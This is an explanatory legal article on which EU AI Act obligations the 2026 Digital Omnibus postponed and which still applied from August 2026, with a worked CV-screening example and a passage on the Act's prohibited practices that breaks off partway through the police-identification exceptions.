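# EU AI Act obligations that the 2026 Digital Omnibus did not delay

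## The AI Act and what the Digital Omnibus postponed

The AI Act, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. As a regulation, it binds companies and public bodies in every member state without first being turned into national law. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties were to start in stages over the following three years. In July 2026, days before the largest of those stages, the EU changed the timetable with a second law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI (the Omnibus). The Omnibus gave companies that make or use high-risk AI systems at least another year to comply. It kept the general application date of 2 August 2026 and the start dates of most duties that do not concern high-risk systems.

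### How the Act sorts AI, and the terms it uses

The Act regulates AI systems more by what people use them for than by how they work. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk. Practices at the top level, such as social scoring, are illegal. High-risk uses are legal, but the companies behind them must meet heavy requirements. The Commission's examples include software that scores exams, credit scoring that can prevent someone from getting a loan, and CV-sorting tools for recruitment. The duties for limited-risk systems, such as chatbots, are mostly to tell people what they are dealing with, and there are almost no duties for the rest, such as spam filters. The same software can fall under different levels depending on where it is used. For example, emotion recognition is illegal in workplaces and schools, with narrow exceptions, and high-risk in most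 other places.

The European Union's *Article 3 Definitions* (2024) defines an *AI system* as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Inference is the main criterion, so the definition covers a program that has learned from past hiring which applications to rank first, but not one that follows a programmer's rule to reject every form with an empty field.

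A *general-purpose AI model* is a model that can competently perform many tasks and that developers can build into many systems. The usual example is the large language model underneath a chatbot. The chatbot itself, with its interface and settings, is an AI system. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, and these rules bind the models' makers whatever the models are used for.

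An invented case illustrates the remaining terms. A software firm in Lyon builds a CV-sorting tool on an American laboratory's language model and sells it under its own brand. The firm is the *provider* of the AI system, meaning whoever develops a system or model, or has it developed, and releases it under its own name. The laboratory is likewise the provider of the general-purpose model, and the Act applies to it even though it is based outside the EU. A supermarket chain that shortlists cashiers with the tool is a *deployer*, someone who uses an AI system under its own authority. The Act excludes personal, non-professional use, so a student who tries out a chatbot at home is not a deployer. *Placing on the market* means making a system or model available in the EU for the first time in the course of business, whether for money or free of charge. The Lyon firm does this when it launches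 the tool for European customers.

The CV-sorting tool is also a *high-risk AI system*. Article 6 gives two routes into that class, which have different dates. The first is through Annex III, which lists uses in areas such as biometrics, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement and border control. Recruitment is on the list. A system with a listed use is not high-risk if its provider shows that it poses no significant risk of harm, which might be true of a tool that only spots duplicate applications, but the provider must document that assessment before launch. The second route is through Annex I, which lists EU product-safety laws. It covers an AI system that is a product under one of those laws, or a safety component of one, if the law requires an outside body to assess the product. Software that guides a surgical robot would be a typical case.

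### The original timetable

A law enters into force on the day it becomes part of the legal order. Its duties bind people only from their application date, which can come much later. The European Union's *Article 113 Entry into force and application* (2024) fixed four application dates for the AI Act:

- 2 February 2025 for the general provisions, including a duty to promote AI literacy, and for the prohibitions.
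- 2 August 2025 for the rules on general-purpose AI models, the supervisory bodies and most of the penalties.
- 2 August 2026 for everything without a date of its own, including the high-risk rules for Annex III uses and the transparency rules.
- 2 August 2027 for high-risk systems that fall under the product laws of Annex I.

The first two dates passed as planned, and the third was the one in trouble.

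### Why the high-risk rules were not ready

The Act's requirements for high-risk systems are general. For example, a system must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Harmonised standards, technical documents that the European standardisation organisations write at the Commission's request, are meant to specify what is appropriate for a CV sorter or an exam scorer. A provider that follows such a standard is legally presumed to comply. Without a standard, the provider has to interpret the requirements itself, and an authority may later disagree.

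Those standards were late. In recital 2 of the Omnibus (recitals are the numbered reasons at the start of an EU law), the EU's legislators attributed a compliance burden "heavier than expected" to this delay and to the late arrival of national supervision and of the arrangements for assessing systems. In recital 40 they repeated these reasons and added that guidance was missing. They concluded that the high-risk rules could not have started properly on 2 August 2026 and that trying to start them then would have raised costs considerably.

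The second reason, that some countries had no authority yet, is a little awkward. Member states had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025, so the governments that adopted the delay in 2026 were partly making up for their own lateness. The same reason would also apply to the prohibitions and many of the transparency duties, which national authorities enforce too, but nobody postponed those on that ground. The missing standards better explain which obligations were delayed, because the high-risk requirements are the ones that depend on them.

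### From proposal to law

An omnibus is a bill that amends several laws at once, and this one came out of a wider campaign to cut red tape. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, a press release by the Council of the EU, where national ministers sit, EU leaders called for a "simplification revolution" in late 2024, and the Commission answered with ten packages of amendments to existing laws. The Commission proposed the AI bill on 19 November 2025 as part of the seventh package.

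The Commission first proposed a conditional delay. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the high-risk duties would have started six or twelve months after the Commission had confirmed that standards and other compliance tools were available. *European Commission issues much anticipated Digital Omnibus* (2025), from SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, put the maximum delay at sixteen months. SCL immediately worried about the uncertain timing, and the legislators came to share that worry. In March 2026, Parliament and the Council both rejected the conditional mechanism and asked for fixed dates.

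Fixed dates are not obviously better than the Commission's scheme. Under that scheme, companies would have learned their deadline only shortly before it arrived, but the duties would have waited for the standards until a latest possible date. Fixed dates let everyone plan, but the duties will start on those dates even if the standards are late again. Recital 40 addresses this risk only by instructing the Commission to have its support measures ready "in due time".

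Parliament adopted its negotiating position on 26 March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to its press release of that day, *Artificial Intelligence Act*. A first attempt at a deal with the Council failed in April, SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes, and the negotiators reached political agreement early on 7 May. Both institutions meant to finish by 2 August, according to Parliament's press release on the deal, which PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* reprinted.

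Parliament approved the agreed text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, which was much less support than in March. The Council adopted it on 29 June, at a meeting of employment and social affairs ministers in Luxembourg, according to the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026). Any formation of the Council can adopt a text once ambassadors have agreed on it. The presidents of the two institutions signed the law on 8 July, the Official Journal published it on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July.

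The two members who steered the bill through Parliament described it differently in the European Parliament's *AI Act*, the press release on the final vote. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, told entrepreneurs that "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act". Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal, spoke of extending "certain timelines" while keeping the Act's structure. McNamara's account fits the text better. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) likewise warned organisations against reading the law as a broad pause.

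### What moved

The Omnibus gave three sets of duties a later date across the board:

| Duty | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk rules for Annex III uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and border control | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules for products under Annex I, such as medical devices, toys and lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| At least one working regulatory sandbox in each member state | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |

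Annex III systems thus gained sixteen months and Annex I systems twelve. The Annex I delay runs from August 2027, because the Act had already given those systems an extra year. Summaries of the Omnibus often measure both delays from August 2026, an easy mistake to make because recital 40 names only that date.

The postponed high-risk rules are Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. For providers, they include risk management, control over training data, technical documentation, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, and a quality management system. The delay also applies to deployers. The supermarket chain with the CV sorter has until December 2027 to meet its duties, which include using the tool according to its instructions and assigning competent people to oversee it.

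For some systems the delay will be permanent, or nearly so. Article 111 exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the high-risk rules started to apply, unless their design is significantly changed afterwards. That cut-off has moved along with the dates. Under Recital 39, a provider that lawfully sold even one unit of a given type and model before the cut-off may keep selling more with no new obligations, as long as the design stays the same. So if the Lyon firm launches its tool in November 2027 and doesn't change the design, it may never have to meet the high-risk requirements for it. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception, since their providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030. Because AI products change often, the practical effect of this exemption depends on what counts as a significant change.

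The Omnibus also reduced the scope of some of the product rules it postponed. It removed machinery from the Act's direct high-risk regime, and the Commission must instead add matching requirements to the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. For other products, such as medical devices, the Commission must specify by August 2027 where an existing safety law already protects people equally well, so that this law can apply in place of the overlapping AI Act duty. The Omnibus narrowed the definition of "safety component" to exclude features that only assist the user or improve performance, provided their failure would not endanger anyone.

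The sandbox deadline applies to governments, not companies. A regulatory sandbox is a controlled setting in which a provider develops and tests a new system for a limited time, under an authority's supervision, before bringing it to market. According to Cuatrecasas, the Council wanted to give member states until December 2027 to open one, but the final text gives them until August.

Smaller adjustments elsewhere, such as four extra months for older generative systems to mark their output, belong to duties that otherwise kept their dates.

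### Six days to spare

To postpone the Annex III duties, the Omnibus had to enter into force before they began. Under the original Article 113, which remained law until 27 July 2026, those duties would have started on 2 August regardless of what the institutions had agreed in May.

The Omnibus entered into force on the third day after its publication on 24 July, a step recital 46 justifies as urgent because of the AI Act's "imminent general application". EU laws ordinarily enter into force on the twentieth day after publication, as the AI Act itself did. On that schedule, the Omnibus would have entered into force on 13 August, eleven days after the high-risk rules began to apply. During those days, the full rules would have bound anyone who launched a new Annex III system, although the standards were unfinished and some countries had no authority to consult. Older systems would mostly have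 been exempt under Article 111. The legislators could have tried to close the gap by making the Omnibus retroactive, but that would have left some dispute over companies' obligations in the meantime.

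## Which rules applied on 2 August 2026

Whether a rule outside the high-risk rules kept its date, whether it kept its wording, and whether an authority could enforce it on 2 August 2026 are separate questions. The literacy duty, for instance, kept its date of February 2025, but its text became weaker on 27 July 2026, and national authorities received the Act's powers to check compliance only that August.

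| Part of the Act | Date kept? | Wording kept? | Enforceable on 2 August 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices (Article 5) | Yes, 2 February 2025. Two new prohibitions start on 2 December 2026. | Yes for the original prohibitions. The Omnibus added two. | Yes for the original prohibitions, where a competent authority was in place |
| AI literacy (Article 4) | Yes, 2 February 2025 | No, the duty is softer | Yes, where a competent authority was in place |
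| Duties of model providers (Articles 53 to 55) | Yes, 2 August 2025. Models from before that date have until 2 August 2027. | Yes | Yes, by the AI Office, which could now also impose fines |
| Transparency (Article 50) | Yes, 2 August 2026. Older generative systems have until 2 December 2026 to mark their output. | Yes for the duties. The procedure for codes of practice changed. | Yes, where a competent authority was in place, except for marking by older systems |
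| Enforcement (Chapter IX) | Yes, 2 August 2026 | No, the AI Office has wider powers | This chapter supplies the powers for the other rows |

Member states had to adopt penalties by 2 August 2025, but Chapter IX, which lets authorities demand documents and order corrections, did not apply until 2 August 2026. In the year between, no authority could use the Act's investigative powers against a company that broke a prohibition. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement for the rules on general-purpose AI models, the prohibitions, the transparency rules and AI literacy.

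The rules that applied on 2 August 2026 bind companies even in member states that had no authority ready to enforce them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) noted around the end of July that only a limited number of member states, including Ireland and Italy, had given the Commission a national contact point, and that several had yet to appoint authorities.

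### Article 113, point by point

Under Article 113, every provision applies from 2 August 2026 unless the article lists it as an exception. As amended, the European Union's text has four exceptions:

- **Point (a)** covers Chapters I and II, which hold the definitions, the literacy duty and the prohibitions. They have applied since 2 February 2025, apart from the two new prohibitions, on AI that makes intimate images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material.
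- **Point (b)**, which the Omnibus left alone, covers the rules on general-purpose AI models, the supervisory bodies, the bodies that certify systems, confidentiality and most penalties. These have applied since 2 August 2025. Point (b) leaves out Article 101, on fines for model providers, so that article follows the general date.
- **Point (c)** contains the postponement. It covers Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, with the two later dates for Annex III and Annex I systems, and leaves out Article 6(5).
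- **Point (d)** covers Articles 102 to 110, which amend other EU laws, such as the one on civil aviation. They have applied since 27 July 2026.

The rules that apply from the general date of 2 August 2026 include Article 50, nearly all of Chapter IX, the rules on testing new systems, the EU database of high-risk systems, and Section 5 of Chapter III, which covers standards, conformity assessment and registration.

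The final text of the Omnibus exempts Article 6(5) from the delay. That paragraph obliges the Commission to publish guidelines on which systems are high-risk, originally by 2 February 2026. The exemption responds to a complaint from Denmark, recorded in the Council of the European Union's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), a collection of remarks by national governments. Denmark pointed out that the draft seemed to postpone the guidelines along with the rules they were meant to explain. The Commission had missed the original deadline by the time of the final text, and it published a draft of the guidelines in May 2026.

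A more important change of wording is that the new point postpones only three named sections. The original point (c), which dealt only with Annex I products, postponed Article 6(1) "and the corresponding obligations in this Regulation". Under the new wording, duties that concern high-risk systems but appear elsewhere in the Act apply from the general date.

### Duties that started without their systems

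Four provisions are in this position:

- **Article 49** requires providers to register Annex III systems in the EU database before launch. They must also register a system that has a listed use but that they consider exempt because it poses no significant risk.
- **Article 72** requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and review experience from their use, under a written monitoring plan.
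- **Article 73** requires those providers to report serious incidents to the authorities. The definition, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), includes deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights.
- **Article 86** gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that a deployer bases on a high-risk system.

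Formally, all four have applied since 2 August 2026. But the Omnibus postponed Article 6, which is in Section 1 of Chapter III and determines which systems are high-risk.

The surrounding text suggests that nobody expected monitoring to start early. The monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation, and the duty to write that documentation was postponed. The Commission's guidance on the plan is due by 2 September 2027, thirteen months after Article 72 formally began to apply but three months before the Annex III rules do. In the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2026), the presidency explained that it had aligned its proposed deadline for the guidance with the new date for high-risk systems.

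Incident reporting is in a similar state. The European Commission's draft guidance, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), ties Article 73 to incidents involving high-risk systems. The Future of Privacy Forum noted that the final version had still not appeared when the Omnibus was published.

The Commission wanted to stop requiring providers to register systems exempt from the high-risk classification. Governments restored the duty, as the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus VII* (2026) records, but shortened the form. Providers no longer have to summarise why they consider a system exempt or list the countries where they offer it. This duty also seems to apply to no systems for now, because the exemption is in Article 6(3) and is postponed along with the classification.

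Digital Policy Alert, a policy tracker, reads the law differently. Its *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* states that Articles 72 and 73 began to apply to makers of certain Annex I products, including medical devices and toys, on 2 August 2026, and that the Omnibus brought this date forward. The change to point (c) would explain this claim. Monitoring and incident reports were plausibly among the "corresponding obligations" that used to start in August 2027, and the general date applied once those words were removed. If so, the Omnibus, which was meant to give manufacturers another year, started two of their duties a year early. That is a strange result, but nothing in the wording of Articles 72 and 73 rules it out. As with the right to an explanation, any practical effect depends on whether a system can be high-risk before Article 6 applies.

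### Does anyone have a right to an explanation yet?

Article 86 is the provision of most direct use to ordinary people. Someone whom a decision affects legally, or in a similarly significant way, can ask the deployer what role the AI system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The person must also consider that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The case that this right has nothing to act on before December 2027 goes as follows:

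1. Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, because no exception in Article 113 covers it.
2. The right arises only when the deployer relied on "a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III".
3. A system becomes high-risk only through Article 6. The definitions in Article 3 do not include the term, and Article 6(2) is the rule under which Annex III systems count as high-risk.
4. For Annex III systems, Article 6 does not apply until 2 December 2027.
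5. So until that date no system fits the description in Article 86, and no deployer owes anyone an explanation under it.

The Commission took this position when national officials asked in late 2025 what the delay would mean for rules outside Chapter III, such as Article 86. According to the Commission's slides in the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus VII* (2025), such obligations "may already apply" but have no practical effect, because no system counts as high-risk until Article 6 applies. The slides concern the proposal, which had a different timing mechanism, but the final text postpones the same three sections, so the reasoning carries over. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, also gives December 2027 as the date for the obligations on Annex III systems.

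On the contrary reading, the words "listed in Annex III" make the third premise false. The annex is public and includes recruitment, and Article 113 does not postpone it. "High-risk" would then mean that a system is on the list, not that it has first acquired a separate status. On this view, a rejected job applicant has been able to demand an explanation since August 2026.

The best support for this reading is the Omnibus's new Article 4a, which allows "providers of such systems", meaning high-risk ones, to process sensitive personal data to find and correct bias. The legislators wanted this permission to apply early so that providers could prepare for the high-risk rules (recital 9). They evidently thought that providers of high-risk systems would exist before those rules applied. They also knew about the problem with Article 86, at least on the Council's side, and did not add that article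 to the list of postponed provisions.

But Annex III itself refers back to Article 6(2), and Article 6(3) exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk. If Article 86 applies without Article 6, it also applies without that exemption. The right would then cover more systems during the delay than after it, which nobody can have intended. A court could avoid this by applying the exemption anyway, but it would then be applying part of an article that the legislators had postponed.

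Article 111(2) also counts against the contrary reading. It exempts both providers and deployers of high-risk systems that were on the market before December 2027, unless the design changes significantly "as from that date". Even if a CV sorter did count as high-risk in September 2026, the exemption would cover it, and no change made in 2026 could bring it under the Act. Article 111(2) would therefore block the claim even if the third premise were false.

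That argument is also open to question. Read literally, Article 111(2) suspends the whole Act for such systems, except the prohibitions, so it would also suspend the transparency duties for a recruitment chatbot. Recital 39 suggests a narrower purpose, since it refers to the provisions "applicable to high-risk AI systems". Article 86 is one of those provisions, so even the narrower reading blocks the claim. Article 111(2) also refers to "the date of application of Chapter III", although parts of that chapter began to apply in 2025 and 2026. The phrase makes sense only if it means the postponed dates, which is how SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) reads it.

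The Commission is probably right, but its slides aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle the point. Scholars do not seem to have written about it yet. Some practical guides are out of date. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, from an anonymous website, gives 2 August 2026 as the start of the deployer's duty, which was correct when Article 6 was due to apply to Annex III systems on that day.

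### A CV-screening tool in September 2026

Suppose the Lyon firm launches its CV-sorting tool on 1 September 2026 and the supermarket chain starts using it that month. The tool ranks applications for cashier jobs, and a recruiter invites the top twenty to an interview. A woman ranked 140th receives a rejection.

The prohibitions bind both companies. If the firm added a feature that inferred applicants' emotions from video interviews, the ban on emotion recognition at work would apply. Both companies must also support the AI literacy of the staff who deal with the tool.

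Article 50's transparency duties do not apply to a program that only ranks applications. If the firm adds a chatbot that questions applicants, it must make sure they know they are talking to a machine. If the tool also writes candidate summaries or rejection letters, the firm may have to mark that text as AI-generated, and would have to do so from the first day, because the extra four months are only for systems launched before 2 August. The American laboratory whose model the firm uses has had its own duties since August 2025, including giving information about the model to companies such as the Lyon firm.

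Very little of the AI Act applies to a tool that only ranks. The firm's and the chain's high-risk duties are all postponed. The chain does not yet have to tell workers' representatives about the tool or tell applicants that software ranked them, because those duties are in Article 26, which is part of the postponed Section 3. If the Commission's reading of Article 86 is correct, the rejected woman cannot ask for an explanation under the AI Act.

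The exemption for older systems will cover this tool, so nothing may change for it in December 2027. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the exemption ends only if someone "substantially" modifies the system after that date. The Act defines a substantial modification partly by whether the provider planned the change in its initial conformity assessment. A tool from 2026 will never have had such an assessment, so it is unclear what an authority should compare a later version with. A change of purpose, such as from ranking applicants to choosing whom to dismiss, would be easier to recognise.

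#### What data protection law adds

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies throughout. Article 2(7) of the AI Act leaves it unaffected, with narrow exceptions, including one for bias testing. The chain needs a legal ground for processing the applications, must tell applicants what it does with their data, and will usually have to assess the risks to them in advance. Article 4a allows the firm to use sensitive data to test whether the ranking disadvantages, for example, people of a certain ethnic origin, but only if other data, including synthetic data, would not work. The firm must restrict access to the sensitive data and delete them afterwards.

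Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. An employer may use them only in limited cases, such as with the person's explicit consent, and normally has to offer human review and a chance to contest the result. Article 22 may still apply when a recruiter is involved. The Court of Justice held in *SCHUFA*, a 2023 case on credit scores, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the company that receives it draws strongly on it. A recruiter who never looks below twentieth place arguably draws strongly on the ranking. The woman could then demand meaningful information about the logic involved. In a 2025 case, the Court held that this includes the procedure and principles actually applied to a person's data.

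If the recruiter really reads all the applications and treats the ranking as one factor among several, Article 22 probably does not apply. Article 86 would then matter most because, as Agent Liability EU explains, it also covers decisions with a human in the loop. The woman can still ask for a copy of her data and sue for discrimination under employment law. National law may protect her further, since Article 2(11) of the AI Act lets member states give workers more protection than the Act does.

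### Whether the remaining rules are enough

The Commission maintains that simplification has not lowered protection. In slides included in the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus VII* (2026), it told national officials that it had searched the whole Act for requirements it could simplify "without undermining" the high level of protection. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Commission's first formal review of the prohibitions and the high-risk list, published in May 2026, found one possible gap in the coverage of systems that generate child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. The new prohibitions address this gap. But that review covered the completeness of the lists, and a complete list of high-risk uses does little to protect an applicant while the duties attached to it are suspended.

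The Commission has also weakened its own explanation of the delay. When governments asked what would happen if the standards were late again, it replied, in slides it showed them in December 2025, that standards are voluntary and that providers can comply without them. This is true, but it was equally true for the 2 August 2026 deadline. The argument for the delay therefore has to be that complying without standards would have been too expensive and uncertain, not impossible.

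Business advisers have mostly focused on the obligations that still apply. *AI Act update*, from Luxembourg's industry federation FEDIL, urges members to check "without delay" whether Article 50 covers their systems. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* calls the date a genuine deadline. Neither assesses whether applicants or borrowers have enough protection while other obligations are delayed.

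The Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit that works on data and AI policy, regards the Omnibus as a targeted intervention that left the Act's core obligations unchanged. That fairly describes the permanent rules. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor were more worried. In January 2026 they supported simpler implementation but asked for stronger safeguards for fundamental rights (Mondaq, 2026).

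Some governments shared the concern. Spain objected that the exemption for older systems leaves them "devoid of effective regulatory oversight", and proposed that all of them comply by 2 August 2030. The final law sets that deadline only for systems intended for public authorities. Spain's description fits the AI Act's own supervision of a tool like the CV sorter, though it is a little strong given the GDPR and the prohibitions. Anyone can complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85, but a biased ranking does not in itself breach the rules that apply now. Bodies that enforce equality law can ask that authority for documents about a system, but the provider may not have written any, because the duty to do so is postponed. These bodies can still use any powers they have under national law to question the employer directly.

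Austria proposed a different compromise in comments collected by the Council of the European Union. The high-risk duties would have started on time and only the penalties would have been delayed, so that authorities could give guidance and request corrections in the meantime. Companies would have had to comply before the standards were ready, the burden the Omnibus was meant to remove. But Article 6 would have applied from 2 August 2026, and the rejected applicant would have had her right to an explanation.

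## Prohibited AI practices

Article 5 of the AI Act lists the uses of AI that the EU bans outright. Eight prohibitions have applied since February 2025. The Omnibus added two more, on intimate images and child sexual abuse material, which have applied since 2 December 2026.

The delay of the high-risk rules has made the scope of Article 5's prohibitions more important. Many practices just outside the prohibitions are high-risk uses, so for now a company or agency using them has few duties under the AI Act, though other laws may still apply.

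### Who can breach the prohibitions

Most of the prohibitions cover placing a system on the market, putting it into service (which includes starting to use a self-built system) and using it. The prohibition on real-time biometric identification by police covers only use, so it does not stop a company from selling such systems.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) are the main aid to interpreting the prohibitions. The Commission approved the draft text on 4 February 2025, two days after the prohibitions took effect. Under the cover note, the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2025), the guidelines would apply only after formal adoption in every EU language. The translations have been available since 29 July 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by Germany's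 network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. The guidelines are not binding, and the Court of Justice has final authority over how the prohibitions are interpreted.

The European Commission considers "use" to include misuse, even misuse that the provider could not have foreseen. An employer who uses a tool to infer the emotions of staff still breaches Article 5 if the tool's terms forbid that use. The deployer is the employer, not the employee who operates the tool on the employer's instructions. A public authority that develops a system for its own use is both provider and deployer.

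The Act exempts activities carried out for national security, whoever carries them out. A private firm that identifies people for an intelligence agency can therefore be exempt, but a police force that borrows a military system for ordinary policing is not. The Act also exempts laboratory research on subliminal techniques before any product exists. Ireland and Denmark have opt-outs from EU policy on police and justice, and may decline some of the rules on law enforcement.

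### The eight original prohibitions

The table gives the conditions of each prohibition. An authority or claimant has to show all of them.

| Practice | What must be shown | What stays outside |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation, Article 5(1)(a) | The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Their aim or effect is to distort behaviour materially by impairing people's ability to decide. Significant harm follows or is reasonably likely. | Lawful persuasion, and manipulation unlikely to cause significant harm |
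| Exploiting vulnerability, (b) | The system exploits a weakness due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The aim or effect is to distort behaviour materially. Significant harm follows or is reasonably likely. | Systems unlikely to cause significant harm |
| Social scoring, (c) | The system rates people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics. The score leads to worse treatment, which is either in a context unrelated to the data or unjustified or disproportionate. | Lawful scoring for a specific purpose with relevant data |
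| Predicting crime, (d) | The system assesses the risk that a person will commit a crime. It relies solely on profiling or personality traits. | Support for a human assessment that already rests on facts linked to a crime |
| Scraping faces, (e) | The system creates or expands a facial recognition database. It does so by collecting facial images from the internet or CCTV without a particular target. | Targeted collection, and databases for other purposes |
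| Emotion recognition, (f) | The system infers a person's emotions. This happens at work or in education. | Medical and safety reasons |
| Biometric categorisation, (g) | The system sorts individuals by their biometric data. The purpose is to infer a sensitive trait: race, religion or philosophical belief, politics, union membership, sex life or sexual orientation. | Labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets |
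| Real-time biometric identification, (h) | Someone uses the system for law enforcement. It identifies people remotely and in real time, in a publicly accessible space. | Three exceptions, under strict conditions |

#### Manipulation and vulnerability

These are probably the hardest prohibitions to prove, because each requires a chain of cause and effect. For example, a betting app might learn when a customer is about to stop, and then send him a false message that a friend has just won. Besides the deception, a claimant would have to show that the message impaired the customer's judgement, that he would otherwise have stopped, and that his losses were significant harm or likely to become so. The company need not have intended any of this, since the effect on behaviour is enough. The prohibition on manipulation also covers harm to groups, so small losses among many customers might together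 amount to significant harm.

If the same app instead identifies people in debt and offers them credit to continue, the claimant can rely on the prohibition on exploiting vulnerability, which does not require deception. By contrast, a shop's chatbot that uses accurate arguments to convince a customer to buy a more expensive phone is only persuading him.

#### A welfare agency's fraud score

If a welfare agency builds a system to predict which recipients of a housing allowance are committing fraud, whether this is social scoring depends mainly on the data and on what the agency does with the score. Mondaq's *Boundaries of AI EU Commission guidance* lists the guidelines' examples of prohibited scoring, which include a welfare agency that estimates the likelihood of such fraud from various unrelated data. Yet fraud detection can be lawful if it has a clearly defined purpose and follows EU or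 national law, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The agency should therefore be allowed to compare the rent and income that people declare with tax records, but probably not to add data about their online friendships or shopping habits.

Some data are harder to classify, such as the number of times someone has moved house. This might predict fraud fairly well, and the agency would argue that it is relevant to a housing allowance. But the test is whether the treatment occurs in a context unrelated to the one in which the data arose. A good statistical correlation doesn't show that the contexts are related. If it did, any data that improved the prediction would be acceptable.

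The agency may breach the prohibition even if it uses only relevant data. If it stops payments to everyone above a certain score before anyone has checked their files, the treatment may be disproportionate.

Mondaq also mentions a labour agency that uses data on marital status, chronic illness or addiction to help decide on employment support, and a tax authority that uses a predictive tool on all taxpayers' returns to choose whom to audit. Stated this briefly, the tax example sounds broader than the prohibition. A tool that looks for errors within the returns themselves uses tax data for a tax purpose, and an audit is not obviously a disproportionate response to an error.

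The fraud score may also fall under the prohibition on predicting crime, if benefit fraud is a crime in that country and the score relies solely on profiling. The European Commission's guidelines list predictions of administrative offences as out of scope, so the same software could be illegal in one member state and legal in another. If neither prohibition applies, a recipient the system wrongly flags has to rely on data protection and administrative law for now, even if the system is high-risk.

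#### Predicting crime

This prohibition applies to software that predicts whether a person will commit a crime based "solely" on their profile or personality traits. For example, software may not mark a man as a likely burglar because of his age, address and unemployment. The prohibition does not cover software that helps detectives assess a suspect whose fingerprints they have found at a burglary, because that assessment started from a fact about a crime.

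The European Commission also excludes predictions about places and companies from the prohibition, so police may use a system that forecasts which streets will have burglaries next week. The exclusion would no longer apply if police then gave each resident a risk score based on their street, because that score would profile a person.

#### Emotion detection in a call centre

*EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) distinguishes prohibited from high-risk emotion AI by the context in which it is used. For example, a single call centre that buys software to detect anger in voices can use it in both prohibited and high-risk ways.

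If the software analyses only customers, the prohibition does not apply, because the customers are not at work or in education. A purchasing clerk who calls from her desk is in a workplace, but it would be odd if the software's legality depended on where each caller sat. Recital 44 of the AI Act justifies the prohibition by the imbalance of power at work and in education, and the call centre has no such power over the clerk.

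Detecting customers' anger is still a high-risk use, with requirements that start in December 2027. The call centre must already tell callers about it under the transparency rules, and it must comply with the GDPR. In 2022 Hungary's data protection authority fined a bank 250 million forints under the GDPR for using software that analysed the emotions of people who called its customer service.

If the software analyses the agents' voices, the centre breaches Article 5 unless it has a medical or safety reason. Recital 44 gives therapeutic use as an example, so a general wish to monitor staff stress is unlikely to be enough. Since a call recording contains both voices, a centre that wants to analyse only customers has to make sure the software ignores the agents.

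A call centre could also rate its agents by how angry their customers sound. The prohibition as worded does not seem to cover this, because the software infers the emotions of customers rather than employees. The agents might still find it about as intrusive as having their own emotions inferred.

The type of data matters too. CX Today's *Could Your Contact Center's Sentiment Tool Break EU Rules?* separates tools that classify the words of a conversation from tools that infer anger, stress or fear from the voice. The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that works from biometric data, such as voices, faces or gestures, so a tool that reads only a transcript falls outside that definition, whatever its vendor calls it. But Article 5(1)(f) does not use the defined term or mention biometric data, so a court could in principle read it to cover transcript tools that employers use on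 staff.

#### Faces and sensitive traits

The prohibition on scraping applies without proof of harm, even if no one has searched the database. It was written with companies like Clearview AI in mind. Clearview, an American firm, collected billions of photographs from the web to sell facial recognition to police, and several European data protection authorities had fined it under the GDPR before the prohibition applied. Searching the web for pictures of one missing child remains legal because the search is targeted. This prohibition also doesn't cover collecting faces to train an image generator, because the result is not a facial recognition database.

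The prohibition on biometric categorisation applies only to the traits it lists. These include sexual orientation and trade union membership but not age, so it does not cover a camera that estimates whether a customer is old enough to buy alcohol. The exception for labelling datasets lets a developer check, for example, whether a collection of photographs contains enough people with dark skin to test a system fairly.

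#### Real-time identification by police

Police may identify people in public in real time only where this is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

- to search for missing people or for specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a terrorist attack
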